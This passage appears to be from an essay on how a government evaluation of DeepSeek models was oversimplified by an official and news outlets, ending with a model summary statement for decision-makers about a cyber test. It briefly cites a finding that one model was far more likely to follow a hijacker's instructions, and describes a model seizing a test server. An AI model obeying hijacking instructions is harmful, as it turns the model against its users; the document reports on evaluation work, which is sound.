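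The key findings further down the same page are more careful. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. The gaps were narrower on question-answering and some knowledge tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Lutnick's description has some basis in the cyber results but is a misleading summary of the whole report.

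The announcement lost other details too:

| Announcement | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" | CAISI compared one DeepSeek model, V3.1, with one smaller American model, which was 35% cheaper on average |
| The best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software and cyber | If DeepSeek solved 50%, this could mean 60% or 70% |
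| DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow a hijacker's instructions | The rates. Twelve times could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8% |
| No general caveat about the results | CAISI's researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review |

News coverage changed the findings further. MeriTalk's headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, attributes Lutnick's phrase to CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models outperformed DeepSeek across 19 benchmarks, omitting the "almost". Some outlets improved on the announcement. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) named the cheaper American model, GPT-5 mini, which the announcement had not named in its cost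 finding.

The political wording also made the technical work easier to dismiss, because it gave readers a reason to doubt CAISI's motives. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report a "hit piece" and cites Lutnick's statement as evidence that it was industrial policy. Hartford develops open models without safeguards, so he has a stake in the argument. Some of his objections are weak. For example, he claims that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but it included OpenAI's gpt-oss. His complaint that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks is fair.

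### Short statements for decision-makers

An official with ten days to act may have only a few minutes to read the result. If the evaluators don't write a short summary, somebody who knows less about the tests will. Issuing a statement quickly can also warn defenders before attackers start using a model. Office of Senator Budd (2026) argues more broadly that CAISI should be allowed to publish because its research helps developers of models and benchmarks.

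However, people tend to keep quoting a simple statement without its caveats, even after the evaluators have corrected the score or a developer has released a new model. For example, by May 2026 CAISI had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro usually cheaper than its closest American rival, so a reader who remembered only that DeepSeek costs more would have been wrong. Keeping a report simple can also mean emphasising the wrong result, because the clearest number may come from the least relevant test.

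The case for short statements is stronger, provided the evaluators write them. The evaluators should put the main limitation in the same paragraph as the result, give both rates instead of only a ratio, and use confidence terms that the report defines. They should also approve every factual sentence in a government announcement before its release.

Officials can still express an opinion, but quotation marks alone will not stop readers from mistaking it for a finding. Lutnick's words were in quotation marks, and MeriTalk still attributed them to CAISI, probably because he had introduced them with "The report is clear that". The confusion would have been less likely if he had begun with "I conclude that".

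For the hospital ministry, whose contractor had one crashed attempt and one disputed success, the whole statement could be:

"The new model took control of the account server in two of nine completed attempts. One success relied on a password we had left in the network by mistake. The best model already available never succeeded. Your threshold for a warning is two successes in ten attempts, so your decision depends on whether you count the disputed success that used the password. Our test network had no defenders, so we cannot say how often an attack on a real hospital would work."
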